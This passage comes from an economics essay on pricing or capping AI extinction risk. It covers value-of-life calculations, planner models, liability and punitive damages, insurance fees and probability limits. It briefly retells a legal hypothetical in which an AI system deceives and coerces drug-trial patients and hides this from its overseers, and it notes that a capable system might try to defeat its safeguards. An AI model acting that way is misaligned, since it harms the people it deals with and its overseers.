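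They then consider a long-run risk that builds up with consumption but never exceeds one in a million a year. With 30 percent growth, they report that the planner would give up about 1 percent of consumption to remove it at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 78 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. Both figures are too high. Under the same utility function, removing even a constant risk of one in a million a year is worth only 0.1 percent of consumption at the higher discount rate and 14 percent at the lower. The published figures match a risk about ten times as large.

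The corrected 14 percent is still a very high price for so small a yearly risk. It comes from adding up centuries of 30 percent growth with almost no discounting, and it falls nearly to zero at a 3 percent discount rate. It is also not a recommended budget, because the calculation assumes that spending the money removes the danger completely.

### One person standing for everyone

All these planners use one utility function and one level of consumption for the whole population. Jones recognizes that poorer people would take larger gambles for higher living standards. In his model with θ = 2, the highest extinction risk a person would accept for unlimited riches is inversely proportional to their consumption. It is 7.1 percent for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, 29 percent for someone at $10,000 and 1.4 percent for someone at $200,000.

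The limit for poorer people should not be taken literally. With θ = 2, the function implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and with θ = 3 the threshold is $11,000. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. The calculation also assumes that the wealth from AI reaches everyone. A person with $10,000 would get three-quarters of the possible gain just from reaching today's American average, which transfers from richer people or ordinary growth could achieve without any risk of extinction.

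These models avoid the main error of linear multiplication because they compare utilities instead of pricing extinction at a fixed number of dollars per life. But they still use the VSL to set the value of being alive, and a one-time risk of 7.1 percent is nearly 1,800 times the average yearly job risk.

The models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces the same risk either way, but Jones concedes that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction, so humanity may be right to accept less risk than its members accept for themselves.

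*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, reports danger and lost services separately instead of on a common scale, and leaves others to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. In Gan's scenario, which draws on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first lowers this to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The reduction in risk looks well worth that loss, but if loss of control meant extinction, the remaining 8 percent would still exceed Jones's limit for unlimited riches with θ = 2. Only longer lives or a lower θ would justify that risk.

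### People who were not asked

A planner's limit is based on what would be best for a typical person, but it does not give anyone permission to impose the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, and Häggström treats such numbers as matters of individual judgment.

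Häggström wants democratic consent from voters who understand the danger. He does not require everyone to agree, since giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large project. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide instead, and they think these people may fear extinction much less than the average person does. A θ of 1 or less might describe such leaders' choices well but misrepresent almost everyone else's.

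In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. If people chose as Jones's model predicts, that majority might accept more risk than Americans would, because most of the world is poorer. Häggström expects the opposite. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, and the economists have none to support their limits.

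## Pricing or capping the risk added by one AI system

The limits in Jones's and Bostrom's models apply to AI as a whole. Regulators, courts and developers usually decide about one system at a time, and a single system may add a risk small enough to price with the VSL.

### The price of one system

Suppose a developer wants to release a system that adds a known probability of extinction. The table shows the price of that risk for Hammitt's person, who has $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, using e = 1, and then for all 8.3 billion people. The last column uses the lower average VSL for each income group of countries.

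| Risk added | Linear price per person | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept | Everyone, at $10 million a life | Everyone, by income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent | $83 million | $14 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $10 | $10 | $83 billion | $14 billion |
| 1 in a thousand | $10,000 | $9,210 | $10,900 | $83 trillion | $14 trillion |

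Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the added risk works in the first two rows. In the bottom row, the amount people would pay to avoid the risk and the amount they would accept to bear it differ by almost a fifth, so it begins to matter whether they have a right to refuse the risk.

Linear multiplication prices extinction risks accurately up to about 1 in 1,500, but a developer could pay for only much smaller risks. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would cover a 1 in 8.3 million risk of extinction. A company worth $1 trillion would have to hand over everything it owns to pay for a risk of 1 in 83,000.

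A developer or regulator can still use the price to choose precautions. A safeguard that costs $200 million is worth buying if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 2.4 in a billion. Weil would like a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait, perhaps six months, for better safety tools. If waiting removed all of that risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the total cost, including the benefits people lose in the meantime, was no more than $83 billion. For an American agency that counted only American lives, the limit would be $3.4 billion.

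Using a lower VSL for poorer countries is less troubling here than in ordinary regulation, where it can make a dangerous factory look cheaper in a poor country than in a rich one. The choice of VSL changes the total by a factor of six, but everyone bears the same extinction risk, so a developer cannot shift it onto the poor.

An error in the probability can easily matter more than that. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests breaking the estimate into steps. For each path to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if capable. If each chance is 1 in 1,000, the path adds a one-in-a-million risk, which adds $83 billion to the bill. If both estimates are a third of the true value, the path should have added about $750 billion. Adding up the known paths also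 gives only a lower bound, because evaluators may have missed some.

### Many systems that each pass

If the risks are independent, ten thousand systems that each add a one-in-a-million risk add about 1 percent in total. A regulator who prices them separately would charge $10 per person for each system, or $100,000 per person in all. But the person with $60,000 would need $260,000 to accept the full 1 percent risk if e = 1, and would refuse any sum if e = 2. Every system could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even though people would reject the whole set.

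If developers paid the compensation, the price would rise with each payment, as it should. With e = 1, the same person would ask about $54 for the ten-thousandth system. But if the payments are only hypothetical, people get no richer, and the price stays close to $10 however many systems the regulator approves.

Pricing each AI system separately causes the opposite error when a government pays to remove risks. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why with two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption unless society averts it. With θ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 percent of their present and future consumption to avert either one while the other still threatens, but only 60 percent to avert both.

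Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Both projects pass a separate test, since 40 is more than 35. But once people have decided to avert one, the most they would give up to avert the other, as a share of what they have left, is

(0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.33

This is less than the 35 percent it costs. Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting just one is best.

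The same thing happens with small projects if there are enough of them. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, society faces many identical catastrophes. Averting each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But society should avert only 17 if θ = 2, and only 6 if θ = 4. With θ = 1, each project can be judged separately, because the benefits and costs then combine in the same way.

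Martin and Pindyck also give a formula for removing part of a risk. If people would give up a share w of consumption to remove all of it, the share they would give up to remove a fraction q is

w(q) = 1 − [1 + q · ((1 − w)^(1−θ) − 1)]^(1/(1−θ))

Suppose people would give up 40 percent of their consumption to remove a danger to which ten AI systems contribute equally. With θ = 2, removing one system's tenth of the danger is worth 6.25 percent of consumption. Valuing each system separately and adding the results therefore gives 62.5 percent, about 1.6 times what people would give up to remove the whole danger.

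These catastrophes reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, while extinction can happen only once. For catastrophes that kill, Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as a loss of at least five times that share of consumption. This conversion cannot be used for a catastrophe that kills more than a fifth of humanity, because the loss would exceed all consumption. But the warning against judging large projects separately does not depend on this conversion, because each further dollar matters more to people who have already spent heavily on safety.

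A regulator could deal with accumulation by keeping a running total of the risk from all systems in use and pricing each new system against it. The total would have to include risk over time, since a system that adds a one-in-a-million risk every year adds ten in a million over a decade. It would also have to allow for shared flaws. If the same defect could make any of ten systems cause extinction, withdrawing one might barely lower the risk.

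A price per system also may not limit how many systems companies build. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the legal distinction between care, such as how cautiously a person drives, and activity, such as how many miles they drive. A developer can take more care with every system while the total risk rises because there are more systems.

### Why ordinary damages do not work

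Under strict liability, people must already pay for the harm caused by some dangerous activities, even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its systems might cause would have a reason to take the right precautions without a regulator having to specify them.

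Nobody can sue after extinction, and a company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer has $100 billion, damages of $10 million a life would use up all of it at 10,000 deaths. The developer could pay no more for a million deaths, or for eight billion, so it has no further financial reason to prevent the larger disasters. Trout defends a legal cap on damages in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) by pointing out that a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

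Insurance raises the limit on the losses a developer can cover, but doesn't remove it. Trout (2025) recommends a law that would push the main developers to insure with a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly, against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the article. The specialized insurer could inspect developers, refuse to cover them or fund safety research. But an insurer whose losses are capped at $10 billion has good reason to prevent a disaster that large, and no financial reason to care whether the disaster goes on to kill everyone.

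### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's answer is to make developers pay after a near miss. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives or coerces some of them and hides this from the people in charge. One hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, with average harm of $1 trillion. It adds punitive damages of

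0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

or $20 million for each patient.

Weil does not say what value of life was used to reach the $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, that sum would correspond to 100,000 deaths. Weil would charge a millionth of "the value of human extinction" for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but gives no figure for that value. In the podcast, the host, Daniel Filan, brought up the $10 million VSL. Weil replied that courts tend to award less because tort law does not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it, and called this a quirk that should be fixed.

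The omission matters because the VSL determines whether anyone could pay the charge. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a 1-in-10,000 risk of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the charge would be $83 billion for the extinction risk and $1 billion for the smaller disaster. If the 0.2 percent in the drug trial were a risk of extinction, the charge would be $166 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

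Weil divides punitive damages among victims with the formula

S = N · (C_P/C_T) · (E_P/E_A)

where S is one victim's share and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is that victim's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction raises the award if precautions against this victim's injury would also have done more than average to prevent a catastrophe. It gives developers little reward for fixing embarrassing small failures while leaving the larger danger in place.

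The $2 billion is enough only if the developer was sure to face such a lawsuit. If the drug trial failure had only a 10 percent chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Viscusi gives the standard remedy for companies that might escape detection, which is to divide the damages by the probability of having to pay them. Here the award would be $20 billion, twice the largest insurance policy. Weil's formula includes this adjustment if C_T is the harm expected in advance, but Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm that actually occurred, which would omit it. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works poorly if developers can be confident that no near miss will come before a catastrophe.

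The possibility of bankruptcy invalidates Weil's further argument that juries can make large mistakes without weakening the incentive, as long as they don't err consistently in one direction. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, the developer has $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $5.5 billion because it can't pay more than $10 billion.

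### Fees and fines before any harm

A government could charge developers before they train a system instead of waiting for a near miss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for every training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one is. The government would pay the experts under a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

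Trout does not give a value of life either. An agency that used the VSL would set the fee at $83 billion for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A developer with $1 billion to spend on fees could then train only systems with a risk of at most 1 in 83 million. For most companies, the fee would therefore act as a limit on the probability of extinction, with a looser limit for richer companies.

The fee must also depend on how dangerous the system is. American nuclear plants paid for government coverage according to their maximum power output, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to operate more safely. A fee based on computing power alone would have the same defect. Trout calls the scheme insurance and would spend the revenue on safety research. But a government could not pay claims after an existential catastrophe either, as Trout concedes in a footnote, so the fee can only discourage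 risk or pay for reducing it.

A fine meant to stop an activity altogether only has to exceed what the offender gains, so it need not cover the activity's full cost. An anonymous writer on the website Extinction Bounties also uses the VSL to price a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, at $82 billion. The writer considers such sums far too large to impose, and suggests that fines of $1 million, repeated if necessary, would be enough to deter skilled people from building frontier AI. The size of such a fine does not show whether the activity was worth the risk, because the government has already decided to ban it.

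Developers have a legal reason not to write down any price for a life. Viscusi describes how Ford compared the cost of moving the fuel tank in its Pinto car with the value of preventing the fire deaths this would avert, at $200,000 each, and left the tank where it was. A jury imposed $125 million in punitive damages. The $200,000 was an average court award and far too low, but using the VSL might not have helped. When Viscusi presented similar cases to almost 700 mock jurors, those told that a company had used a higher value of life wanted to punish it more heavily, to send it a message. Viscusi proposes protecting companies in court if they follow the government's methods and reject only safety measures that fail a cost-benefit test.

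### Limits on probability

A regulator could cap the probability of extinction instead of pricing it. Kent proposed a limit of less than one expected death, which means a risk below 1 in 8.3 billion with 8.3 billion people alive. At the usual VSL, a risk of that size would cost $10 million in total. Kent anticipated the objection that people ignore much larger risks, such as an American's yearly chance of about 2 in 100 million of dying in a shark attack. He answered that the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 is better than the same chance of losing $1 million.

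The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a looser limit for AI. In late 2025 he asked companies for proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. If losing control meant extinction, this would allow 83 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, the remaining risk would cost 10 cents per person a year, or $830 million in total.

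A limit still implies a value for each life saved. Suppose a system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year and exceed Russell's limit by 1 in 100 million. Banning it would give up $10 billion to prevent 83 expected deaths, or about $120 million for each. Regulators may have good reasons to pay that much, such as concern for future generations and the lack of consent, but the limit alone does not show whether they considered the cost.

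No amount of testing could show that a system meets such a limit. Even if the failure were safe to observe, testers would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its rate was below 1 in 100 million. Engineers usually support such figures by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. That works only if the safeguards fail independently, which is hard to assume when a capable system might try to defeat all of them.

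AI developers have been more willing to define catastrophic harm than to set an acceptable probability for it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used similar figures to define severe harm. Neither document set an acceptable probability for such an outcome. The death and damage figures are not equivalent at a VSL of $10 million, since 1,000 deaths would come to $10 billion, while the lowest damage figure would be $100 billion. The figures help a company decide which dangers to study, but not whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is too high.

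A government that limits total risk also needs a rule for dividing it among systems. If it allows a total risk of one in a million over a decade and expects 100 systems, each could be allowed one in 100 million. Developers would compete for these allowances, and the first to arrive might use them up on systems of little value. Selling the allowances would direct them to the systems that earn the most. This would bring back a price on risk, although the government would no longer have to choose it.

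### Shares of consumption, consent and welfare weights

Martin and Pindyck measure willingness to pay as a share of consumption, so the total never exceeds what people could pay. In their later work on pandemics, they estimate this share at more than 10 percent, partly because people also face the threat of economic disasters.

To calculate the share, an analyst needs a value for θ, a discount rate and a list of other possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck's 2015 article calculates it for seven catastrophes, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. With θ = 2, the shares for averting each one alone add up to 46 percent, but people would give up only 34 percent to avert all seven. With θ = 4, the figures are 91 and 44 percent. For a single AI system with a one-in-a-million risk, the method adds little, because the VSL already gives almost the same answer. It is more useful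 for the combined risk from many systems, but the result then depends heavily on θ.

A consent standard would require a developer to ask people before exposing them to a risk. If the risk were one in a million, the developer could in principle offer everyone $10, or a sum scaled to their income. Some people would still refuse, and children could not give meaningful consent. If a majority could decide for everyone, as Häggström proposes, the developer would not have to pay anyone, but voters would have to judge a probability that experts disagree about. They would also have to vote on the total risk, since voting separately on each of 10,000 systems would repeat the problem of approving them one at a time.

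A welfare function can weigh people's welfare directly instead of adding up their dollars. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income, as it is with θ = 1, and everyone's VSL is 160 times their income. A rich person would then pay more to remove a given risk, but each of those dollars would count for proportionally less, so the same risk would have the same weight for everyone.

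To turn this weight back into a price, we have to choose whose dollars to use. If the people paying for safety earn $62,500 a year, the income at which the rule gives a VSL of $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $83 billion of their money. If they earn the world average of about $15,400, it is worth about $20 billion. The higher figure seems right for an American developer with well-off shareholders, and the lower one for a program that draws on everyone's income equally.

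This method treats lives equally without requiring poor people to pay as much as rich ones. But using it requires agreement on how to compare one person's gains with another's, and different values of θ give different weights. Applying it to large risks also requires an assumption about how much better it is to be alive than dead. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, that assumption changed the acceptable risk more than fiftyfold.
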